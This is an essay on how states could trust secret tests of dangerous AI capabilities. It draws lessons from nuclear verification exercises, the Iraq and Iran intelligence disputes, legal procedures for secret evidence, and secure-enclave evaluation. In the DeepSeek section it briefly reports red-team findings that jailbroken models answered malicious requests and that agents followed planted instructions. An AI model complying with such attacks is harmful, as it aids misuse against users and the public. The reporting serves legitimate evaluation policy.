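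None of these models settles who should write a test of whether an AI system can help design nuclear weapons. An AI regulator built like the FDA would still need to know whether a system's answer about a warhead was right, and it would probably have to ask a nuclear weapons laboratory. The European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food may be a more useful example. Companies that want approval must supply a method for detecting their product, and the laboratory checks that the method works, so a company with an interest in the result doesn't make the final judgment on its own method. The telecommunications model could help with the threshold, which every party could vote on and revise without seeing the test questions.

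### The September call and the two presidents

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, 22 political leaders proposed something close to the first of the four regimes. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

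The call's first signatories, on 21 September 2026, came from 20 countries and the European Commission. None of them leads a state with nuclear weapons. They include the presidents of South Africa, which dismantled its own weapons, and Kazakhstan, which gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list. India and Pakistan were also missing. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call, but it is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

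The leaders object to exclusion in general. They don't want new safety measures to widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and they want the expertise to judge models for themselves. Their statement doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or tests that only some governments can read. It asks for evaluators to be able to examine companies' models. A secret test would also raise the problem of who can see the evaluators' questions, and the signatories might well disagree about that. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to NATO, for example, and may be readier than Kenya to trust a test written in Washington.

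The United States and China have begun their own talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Bessent described the plans on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

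According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said that the two presidents wanted a relationship based on balance and reciprocity. Reciprocity between two countries does not commit them to anything toward other countries. The two governments could also exchange best practices without agreeing on a test. For example, American officials could explain how they elicit a model's full ability without revealing any questions about warheads, and each government could go on testing its own companies' models as before.

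The summit in Shenzhen the following week clarified little. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent afterwards announced an understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is unclear whether they would include testing.

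At the same summit, VOA reported, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That makes an international body with power over American models unlikely while he is president. An arrangement between the United States and China, or one in which each tests its own companies, is easier to imagine, but it would still have to survive their competition. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected.

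The NPT also began with a text that two rivals had agreed on. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. The drafts had no article committing anyone to disarmament negotiations. Mexico and other countries pressed for one, and the January 1968 version included it, but without a deadline. If Washington and Beijing ever present a finished test, other governments will have the most influence before they sign, so they should ask then for deadlines on any commitments they are offered in return.

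## Grounds for trusting a test one cannot read

To have grounds for trusting a finished test from Washington or Beijing, a government needs evidence that would probably look different if the test were bad. It might instead take the test writers' word that the test works, because it likes them, depends on them or has no experts of its own. But a government can defer in this way to a bad test as easily as to a good one.

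An outsider can get some evidence for trusting a test without reading it. Suppose a customer with a nut allergy asks a bakery with a secret recipe whether a loaf contains nuts. She would be deferring to the baker if she ate it because he said no. Sending a slice to a laboratory first would give her grounds for trust without revealing the recipe, but she would also need some assurance that the laboratory test has not been compromised and is valid for the kind of nut she is allergic to.

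In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), Norway and the United Kingdom similarly distinguish trust, an expectation about someone's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two friendly states may trust each other but be poor at noticing if one starts to cheat, while two hostile states may be very good at it. The two governments concluded that checks on the dismantling of warheads must produce high confidence however much the states trust each other. That is a sensible standard for AI tests too, since the states that write them may be rivals and the other parties may have reason to suspect them both.

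### The American case against Iraq

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. His government wanted the council's support for disarming Iraq, by force if necessary, and invaded six weeks later. Much of his evidence was secret. "I cannot tell you everything that we know," he said, but he assured the council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made (The White House, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, 2003).

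Colin Powell showed the UN Security Council a satellite photograph of 15 bunkers at a munitions site called Taji. He said that four of them held chemical weapons, and pointed to a security building and a decontamination vehicle as signs. He admitted that such pictures were hard for him to interpret, and said that the experts who read them needed years of experience. The other ministers could see a truck, but as with a secret answer key, they had to take an American analyst's word for what it meant. Nine days later, Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological weapons inspectors, told the council that the activity at the site could just as easily have been routine. He could challenge the interpretation because Powell had shown the pictures and his own inspectors knew the site.

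Iraq did not have the weapons of mass destruction that American intelligence agencies had said it had. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about those weapons, but found no sign that they had distorted the evidence. They had collected too little good information, analysed it badly and failed to make clear how much they were assuming. This finding concerns the agencies, not the politicians who used their work. If the commission was right, even a perfect guarantee of the analysts' honesty would not have helped the Security Council much.

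Powell's corroboration was also weaker than it seemed. He cited four sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons (quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*). The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that the main American estimate that Iraq had biological weapons relied almost entirely on one of them, an informant codenamed Curveball. American military intelligence had already warned that another, an Iraqi major, was a fabricator.

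German intelligence handled Curveball, refused to vouch for his information, and would not let the CIA see the original transcripts of his interviews, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA was therefore in much the same position as a government that can't read a test. It had far more money and expertise than most such governments would have, but Curveball's claims still ended up in Powell's speech.

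A state should still consider secret evidence from an interested party. In October 1962 the United States showed the UN Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the missiles were there. A suspicious state should give such evidence less weight, and it can work out how much less with simple arithmetic.

### How much a positive result is worth

In this invented example, 200 of every 1,000 models that developers submit are dangerous, so an untested model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. An honest test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore flags 180 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 82 per cent chance of being dangerous (180 ÷ 220).

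Now suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the author rigged the test to flag everything. On average, it should expect the following for every 1,000 models:

1. In the 70 per cent of cases where the test is honest, it flags 126 dangerous models and 28 harmless ones.
2. In the 30 per cent where the author rigged it, it flags 60 dangerous models and 240 harmless ones.
3. Together, these make 186 dangerous models and 268 harmless ones.
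4. A flagged model therefore has a 41 per cent chance of being dangerous (186 ÷ 454).

Suspicion of rigging halves the chance that a flagged model was flagged correctly, from 82 to 41 per cent, even though the test is probably honest. A government that thinks a wrongful restriction is as bad as a miss should restrict a model only if that chance is above 50 per cent, so it should accept the first result and reject the second. Even if the honest test never made a mistake, the figure would rise only from 41 to 45 per cent, because nearly all the expected wrongful flags come from the possibility of rigging.

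A second test by a rival author might help more. Suppose the rival's test is just as accurate and just as likely to be rigged, but whether one author cheats is independent of whether the other does. The second test would flag 173 (93 per cent) of the 186 dangerous models that the first test flagged, and 90 (33.5 per cent) of the 268 harmless ones. A model flagged by both tests would therefore have a 66 per cent chance of being dangerous.

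If the two authors share a bias, so that either both rigged their tests or neither did, the second result is almost worthless. If neither test is rigged, the second removes nearly all of the 28 harmless models that the first flagged by mistake, but if both are rigged, all 240 remain.

| Evidence | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
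| One honest test | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| One test, 30% chance of rigging | 186 | 268 | 41% |
| Two tests, independent bias | 173 | 90 | 66% |
| Two tests, one shared bias | 173 | 241 | 42% |

Agreement between rival states helps establish trust in a test only if the rivals have no common interest against third states. That may depend on whose model they are testing. If American and Chinese testers both flag a Chinese model, the Chinese result is convincing because it costs a Chinese company money. If they both flag a Korean model, each has removed a competitor, and the Korean government should worry that the result reflects their shared interest.

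Suspicion that a test is lenient likewise weakens its clearances. When an honest test clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 2.6 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the author rigged the test to clear every model, the chance of danger falls only to 8.7 per cent. A country with no AI companies has more to fear from a dangerous model than from a wrongful restriction, so it should care more about that difference than about anything in the table.

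### Planting harmless models

Other states could also check the test. They could choose five models they already know to be harmless, remove any indication of where the models came from, and submit them along with the real ones.

A test rigged to flag everything would fail on the first of these, so a clever author would be subtler. Suppose that a rigged test flags only half of such models, and that there is again a 30 per cent chance of rigging. All five models pass. An honest test, which wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, would pass all five about 77 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). A rigged one would do so about 3 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). The chance of rigging is now

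(0.30 × 0.031) ÷ (0.30 × 0.031 + 0.70 × 0.774) = 0.017, or about 2 per cent.

The check makes the next positive result much more informative. If the subtly rigged test flags every dangerous model, a positive result would have meant a 56 per cent chance of danger before the check and means about an 80 per cent chance after it. This is nearly as high as the chance given a positive result from an author whom everyone knows to be honest.

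The parties should agree in advance what to do if a planted model fails, because an honest test will flag at least one of the five nearly a quarter of the time. Exactly one failure is slightly more likely with the honest test than with the rigged one, so it should reduce the suspicion of rigging from 30 per cent to 25, though a government that had just seen the test make a mistake might find this hard to accept.

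Test authors may recognise the planted models. Only a few companies build leading models, industry followers know roughly when each will have a new one ready, and a model's style, or its answer when asked who made it, may reveal its maker. A dishonest author that recognised the five planted models could treat them fairly and still cheat with the rest. If there is an even chance that it would recognise them, five passes reduce the probability of rigging only from 30 per cent to 18 per cent.

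Choosing which models to plant is also difficult. It is easiest to be sure that small, old models are harmless, but a test rigged against advanced competitors would pass them anyway. Models near the threshold would be a better check, but people disagree about how dangerous those are. The planted models should also resemble the models the test is most likely to be biased against. A test biased against Korean models may still pass five French ones.

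To check whether the test is too lenient, states that cannot read it would have to submit models known to be dangerous. In biology, they might train a model to be good at the laboratory skills that open tests measure, and keep it under guard. In nuclear weapon design, they would need help from a state that wrote the test to confirm that their model was dangerous, and building it could breach the treaty that the test is meant to enforce.

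### Sealing the test

If planted models give good results in March, the author might still change the test in April. Cryptographers have a simple way to prevent this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the string to the file, or find two files that produce the same string. An author state could use one like this:

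1. It puts the questions, answer key and grading software into one file, along with a long random number so that outsiders can't confirm a guess at the contents.
2. It publishes the file's hash before developers declare their new models.
3. Whoever runs the test computes the hash again and publishes it with the score.
4. If the strings match, every developer has faced the same test.

If the state writing a test had to publish a hash of it in advance, it could no longer add questions after hearing what a rival's next model was good at. The state would have to be limited to one hash per test, because otherwise it could prepare ten versions and choose among them later.

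A test fixed entirely in advance may understate a model's ability, because getting a model to show its full ability often means adapting the test to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside testers get more reliable results when they have deeper access to the model and time to rerun and adapt their tests. It notes that two outside testers had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models. A treaty could fix the questions and the answer key but let testers vary the prompts and software tools, as long as they kept a record of the changes.

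A hash alone doesn't prove that anybody ran the test. An official could publish the right hash and then use another file or invent the score. A secure enclave addresses this. It is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the owner can't read, and it contains a secret key that the hardware can use to sign statements about the software running inside. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used one to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the developer.

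In their protocol, the enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect and signs a statement confirming that it is running that software. After both parties check the signature, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases an overall score, along with a signed public record that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Customers can then use another enclave to confirm that the model answering them is the one that earned that score. This would matter under a treaty, since a developer might otherwise submit a weak model and sell a strong one.

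Schnabl and colleagues tried this successfully on three public tests with a small version of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. This would be tolerable for a short weapons test. If 120 questions each needed a 1,000-token answer, the enclave would take about 18 hours and cost around $7.

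Model size is a bigger problem. The researchers had to compress Llama to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary chip. If a treaty set a threshold of 55 per cent, the enclave would correctly report a score below it, even though the uncompressed model exceeds it. Enclaves on specialised AI chips could run larger models and would probably reduce the overhead to about five times, but in 2025 they could not yet spread one model across several chips, as the largest models require.

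OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already piloted enclaves for AI evaluation. Schnabl and colleagues thought its approach lacked generality and was hard to reproduce. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that enclaves still required all parties to be online at once. They added that such tools probably needed to become more efficient and easier to operate before evaluators could rely on them at scale.

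Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the enclave, which in the Llama experiment was Amazon. China might not accept an American company's signature on the result of an American test. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. But each additional enclave is another place the questions could leak from. A state that wrote the test might well refuse to put questions about warheads into a Chinese-made enclave, and China might refuse a result from any other kind.

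A more basic limitation is that the enclave cannot show whether a test is any good. In the protocol, the tester and a regulator agree on the test before it goes into the enclave, so someone other than its author has read it and judged it good enough. A test based on weapons secrets may have no such reader. The enclave would then certify only that the testers had run a particular file on a particular model.

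Sealing the test would still make the blind check stronger, because if the author never handled the models, its staff could not recognise the planted ones. A dishonest author might get around this by hiding a question in the test about who made the model and changing the grading based on the answer, so the states planting the models should train them to give misleading answers.

### Norway plays a nuclear power

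Governments have practised checking secret objects with equipment that both sides have reason to distrust. In 2007 Norway and Britain began working out how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm, without learning how to build a warhead, that a nuclear-armed state was dismantling one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two governments, describes this as the first time two such states had tried to work together on the problem.

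To avoid passing on real secrets, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power about to dismantle its last ten bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to watch. The exercise took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, after a preparatory visit in December 2008. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

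In June 2009 the Luvanian inspectors followed an item from one sealed container to the next for several days. They changed their clothes on entering the secure area, gave up their phones and watches, and took notes on numbered pads that the hosts checked afterwards. They closed doors and containers with glitter seals, whose random patterns they could photograph and compare later.

Each stage used an information barrier, a device that the two countries had designed together. It measured the radiation from a closed container, compared it with the declared material, showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The inspectors saw only the light, so they needed good reason to trust the device. The designers built it from ordinary commercial parts, and the inspectors could ask the hosts to replace any part, then take the original away to examine it. This is a useful precedent for AI tests,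 because two states might accept a jointly designed enclave even if each would reject one designed by the other.

The light was green all four times, and the inspectors reported high confidence that they had followed the same object throughout. The hosts were satisfied that they had revealed nothing sensitive. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly, and the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The two sides also only pretended to check most of the equipment for tampering.

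The most important failure was that the inspectors could not confirm that the object was the bomb Torland had declared. Specialists call this the initialization problem. The inspectors could show that whatever entered the building had gone through every stage of dismantling, but Torland could have started with a fake. In the terms used for AI tests, the exercise achieved a good deal of integrity but did not settle validity. Norway and Britain asked for documents about the object's history, but these had limited value without supporting measurements.

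A second exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, was more realistic and went worse. Britain hosted and Norway inspected. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to answer requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the container was made. This excessive secrecy made even integrity hard to establish, because the Norwegians couldn't tell whether anyone could defeat the seals or fool the radiation detector. They also left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process.

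Norway and the United Kingdom then tested the information barrier on real plutonium, at a Scottish nuclear site in 2012 and using standard samples in 2014. By 2015 it could confirm in a laboratory that plutonium was above an agreed grade, but the two countries still called it a research tool. They also noticed that hosts and inspectors had become friendlier as they worked together, and warned in 2015 that such familiarity could lead one side to mistake its trust in the other for confidence in the process.

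Established arms control has done better than these experiments. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests. Weaker systems had failed earlier, and his count would miss any undetected failures. But the record suggests that states can protect important secrets and still catch cheats. It gives less assurance that a capability test is valid, because inspectors counting missile launchers can usually tell that they are counting the right thing.

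### Matching warheads without seeing them

An information barrier records the secret before hiding it, so one side may worry that the other has tampered with the electronics or is using them to spy. Barak, Glaser and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

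Their method compares a warhead awaiting dismantlement with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors fire neutrons through each one and count how many reach a grid of detectors on the other side. The detectors contain a material in which neutrons leave tiny bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. The raw counts would reveal the warhead's design, much as an X-ray reveals bones. Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out how the protocol hides them:

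1. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads two detector grids with bubbles that form a negative image of the reference warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which grid to use with which warhead.
3. The neutrons add a positive image to each negative.
4. If the two warheads match, both grids end up uniform, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles at every point, and at one point the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 1,200. The host loads 3,800 bubbles there in advance. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 5,000, apart from random variation. A fake missing some material might let through enough neutrons to make 1,900, bringing the total to 5,700.

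The host could prepare one grid to hide the fake, but it doesn't know which grid the inspector will use on which object, so it has an even chance of being caught in each round. After five rounds, its chance of going undetected is 1 in 32. A test that flags half of all harmless models is equally unlikely to pass five of them in a row.

The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later demonstrated the comparison on physical objects, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported. Similar proofs for software could show that a model produced a given score without revealing the model or requiring anyone to trust the maker of an enclave. But Schnabl and colleagues describe the existing versions as orders of magnitude slower than an enclave, which is itself slow.

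The warhead protocol can't prove that the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, a second fake will match it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by picking the reference warhead at random from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with fakes.

A secret AI test needs a reference too, which might be a set of models whose danger people have established in some other way. For laboratory work in biology, researchers could measure how much several models help beginners by running trials like the one Hong and colleagues carried out in the open. Other governments could then check whether the secret test gave its highest scores to the models that helped most. Nobody can run such a trial for nuclear weapon design, and an AI treaty has no equivalent of the missile on active duty.

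## Challenging a decision that rests on secret evidence

A secret test can pass every outside check and still be wrong about a particular model. For example, a test written in good faith might wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless models. If a company's model is wrongly flagged, its government needs a way to challenge the decision. Courts and international bodies have faced similar demands from people and states accused on secret evidence, and they took years to find even partly satisfactory answers.

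### What a right to challenge contains

To challenge a decision that rests on secret evidence, a state needs notice of the decision, enough time to respond, and a summary of the reasons that is specific enough to answer. It also needs standing, which is the legal right to bring a challenge. A reviewer independent of both sides must be able to read the secret material, disagree with the state that wrote it, and order a remedy, such as a new test or an end to the restriction.

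A state should have standing to challenge a restriction on its company, and any party that a wrongly cleared model could harm should have standing to challenge the clearance.

A challenge can rest on any of four grounds. Suppose a model scores 74 per cent on a baking test with a threshold of 70. Its developer could complain that the testers ran the wrong version of the model, that they gave marks for bad advice, that good answers don't help beginners to bake, or that the threshold is too low. The reviewer needs different evidence for each complaint, as this table shows.

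| Object of challenge | What the challenger needs | Does the reviewer need the secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Proof of which model and test the testers used, with their settings | Rarely |
| The grading | Marks for each group of questions | Yes |
| The test's validity | The method, error rates and evidence behind them | Usually, for a test built on weapons secrets |
| The threshold | The reasons for choosing it | No |

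A reviewer can check whether the parties followed their own rules when they set the threshold, but only the parties should be able to change the threshold.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In 2008 the IAEA was asking Iran about documents that suggested Iran had studied how to build a nuclear warhead for a missile. Diplomats called this work the "alleged studies". Other governments had supplied the documents, and the Agency said it wasn't authorised to give Iran copies of much of the material. The Agency nevertheless told Iran that it couldn't give assurances that the country had no undeclared nuclear activities until Iran resolved the questions (IAEA, 2008).

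AFP's *IAEA urges Iran to come clean on alleged nuke warhead studies* (2008) reports that Iran dismissed the allegations as "forged" and "fabricated" and protested that it hadn't seen the evidence. Its ambassador had earlier complained that Iran had no time to respond, and that the material it had been shown, mostly American intelligence, consisted of "unauthenticated copies". He also argued that missiles and explosives fell outside the list of questions Iran had agreed to answer.

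In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei sided with Iran on one point by calling on the governments that had supplied the documents to let him share them. But he also wanted Iran to explain which parts were correct, which were fabricated and which had a non-nuclear purpose, and to support its answers with documents and access to people. Even an innocent state would find this hard to do without copies. Iran did know what its own engineers had done, though, and a blanket denial gave the inspectors little to check.

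In November 2011 the Agency set out its evidence in 12 areas, giving Iran something closer to a usable summary. IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that the Agency had judged the information "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources that agreed on the technical content, the people and the dates. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 still produced no agreement on how to resolve the questions.

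Iran and the Agency finally agreed on a procedure in July 2015, alongside the wider nuclear deal. Iran sent written explanations on 15 August, and the Agency replied on 8 September with questions arranged under the same 12 headings. For each, it listed the original indicators, what it had learned since 2011 and what it still wanted to know. Experts from both sides then met in Iran, and inspectors visited particular sites. Iran confirmed much of what the Agency had heard about the organisations involved but denied that they had formed a weapons programme.

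The IAEA had already dropped one suspicion after rechecking its own measurements. Several kilograms of natural uranium had seemed to be missing from Iran's records, but in 2014 the IAEA decided the discrepancy was within the normal margin of error. In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA judged that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear bomb, and that some uncoordinated work continued afterwards. According to the text in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work never went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of any such work after 2009.

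On 15 December the Agency's board voted to close the matter, noting that the agreed steps had taken place on schedule. RFE/RL's *IAEA Closes Decade-Long Probe Of Iran's Nuclear Program* said this removed an important obstacle to the nuclear deal. Iran had warned that it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless the matter was closed, according to AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015). Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* objected that on most of the 12 issues the Agency had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. Nobody had issued a ruling that bound both sides, and three weeks later Iran submitted its own evaluation of the Agency's assessment.

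In 2018 Israel revealed documents that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran called these fake too, but Western specialists who examined some of them thought they were genuine and that they confirmed a weapons programme before 2003. So Iran may have had a fair complaint about the procedure and still have given false answers to the questions. The parties to an AI treaty should expect that a right to challenge will sometimes help a state that is hiding something.

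### Kadi and the Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence, and he had no independent body to appeal to. But the European Union had frozen his assets through its own regulation, so he challenged the regulation in EU courts.

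Kadi lost in 2005, when judges decided that they had almost no power to review what the Security Council required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed and annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had given him neither reasons nor a hearing. It left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct this. The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and froze his assets again.

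Kadi went back to court and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in July 2013. By then he had notice and a summary of the reasons, most of which the judges thought specific enough to answer. He had answered them in detail, and the EU had produced no evidence in return. The court held that the authorities had to show that at least one reason was well founded, and that Kadi did not have to disprove them. The authorities could withhold evidence from him on security grounds, but if they also withheld it from the judges, the judges would decide without it.

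The Security Council had meanwhile created an Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly because of such cases. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, collected information from governments, put questions to the listed person and reported to the committee. At first the committee could ignore her, and an accusing state could keep a name on the list just by refusing to agree to its removal. After June 2011, if she recommended removing someone, the removal took effect after 60 days unless every committee member voted against it or one of them referred the case to the full Council.

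Prost could not order any government to show her its secrets. Some agreed in advance to share confidential material, and others decided case by case. A government that refused weakened its own case, since she could hardly rely on evidence she hadn't seen. Kadi used this procedure, and the committee removed him in October 2012, eleven years after listing him. In 2013 the Court of Justice nevertheless thought that the Ombudsperson gave people less protection than a court would.

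### Special advocates and the gist

British courts can hear secret evidence in a closed session, without the affected person or his own lawyers present. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, stays to represent his interests. She can argue that the evidence is weak or that the government should disclose more of it. But once she has read the secret material, she can't discuss the case with him without permission. If a secret report says he met a bomb-maker in Leeds on 4 March, she can't simply ask him where he was that day.

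In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights considered this system in *A v United Kingdom*, a case brought by men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It ruled that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. Some of the men knew enough because the government had told them about particular meetings, with names, dates and places, but four did not. In two of those four cases the government had disclosed evidence that the men had raised or moved money, but not its evidence that the money was for terrorism.

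Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The government could withhold sources and details, but it had to reveal the gist of the allegations even if that harmed security. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, thought the European court's ruling was wrong but accepted that Britain had to follow it. The government later withdrew AF's order rather than disclose more.

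People do not always have a right to know the gist of the secret evidence against them. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court denied it to Tariq, an immigration officer who claimed that he had lost his security clearance because of discrimination. The court's reason was that his liberty was not at stake. But the Court of Appeal ruled that Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, had to be told enough to answer the case against it. The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank in 2009 because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The bank won in the Supreme Court in 2013, partly because the Treasury had given it no chance to respond before acting. The judges examined the secret material in a closed session, but this made no difference to the result.

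### What carries over to states and AI models

Kadi and the British detainees relied on human rights, which protect people against governments. Companies have some of these rights, as Bank Mellat showed, but a state can't claim a right to liberty or a private life. A state's right to challenge a coverage decision would have to come from the treaty, so governments should negotiate it before they join. If the treaty restricted any model that scored above a given level on a secret test, there would be very little to appeal, and the rule would also be open to the secret-law objection.

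The gist rule needs the most adjustment. A developer who learns what the test covers can retrain the model, whereas a terrorism suspect who learns the gist of the case can't change where he was. A government told that its model solved a certain problem in making a weapon may also learn that the problem has a solution. A safer gist would give scores for broad groups of questions and a sentence on the kind of help the model gave. Each gist would still reveal something, so the parties might allow one appeal for each model and replace the questions after a few appeals.

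A developer is better placed than a suspect in one respect, because it can question its own model as often as it likes. It can say what the model knows, how that compares with older models, and what the training data left out. The special advocate can use all of this, but she will need a scientist to help her judge a technical answer key.

The parties should adopt the burden-of-proof rule from Kadi's case. The state that wrote the test holds the evidence, so it should have to show that evidence to the reviewer or be unable to rely on it. An Ombudsperson who depends on voluntary cooperation is a poor model. The treaty could instead make access for reviewers a condition of using any secret test.

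A quick appeal matters more with AI than it did for Kadi. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. A company could therefore lose its entire lead over competitors during an eight-month appeal.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models illustrate how much an outsider can contest when the tester publishes its methods. The centre reported its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, some public and some private.

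The DeepSeek models did worse than the American models on almost everything. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". A Chinese appellant would certainly quote his remarks, although they don't make the figures wrong.

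Hartford (2025) objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that nobody could reproduce or verify CAISI's private tests. He was right, though he has an interest in the argument because he makes AI models without safeguards. But he wrongly claimed that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when it had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. He accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse, and blamed a smaller budget for safety training. He mainly disputed what the government inferred from the results.

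*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran copies of the models itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. DeepSeek could reasonably object that its service might have had further safeguards. CAISI could answer that criminals can avoid those safeguards by downloading the models.

CAISI published more detail when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI estimated the delay at eight months, using nine tests chosen before it saw the results. Two of the tests are not public, but CAISI published every score, so anyone can check how much the estimate depends on them. The table gives simple averages of the published scores.

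| Tests included | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 72.1% | 76.9% | 4.8 points |
| The seven public tests | 79.9% | 81.3% | 1.4 points |
| The public tests without cyber | 87.8% | 87.2% | −0.7 points |

(The last row leaves out a cyber test on which CAISI had estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI's own method is better than a simple average, because it allows for the difficulty of each task and gives five subjects equal weight.)

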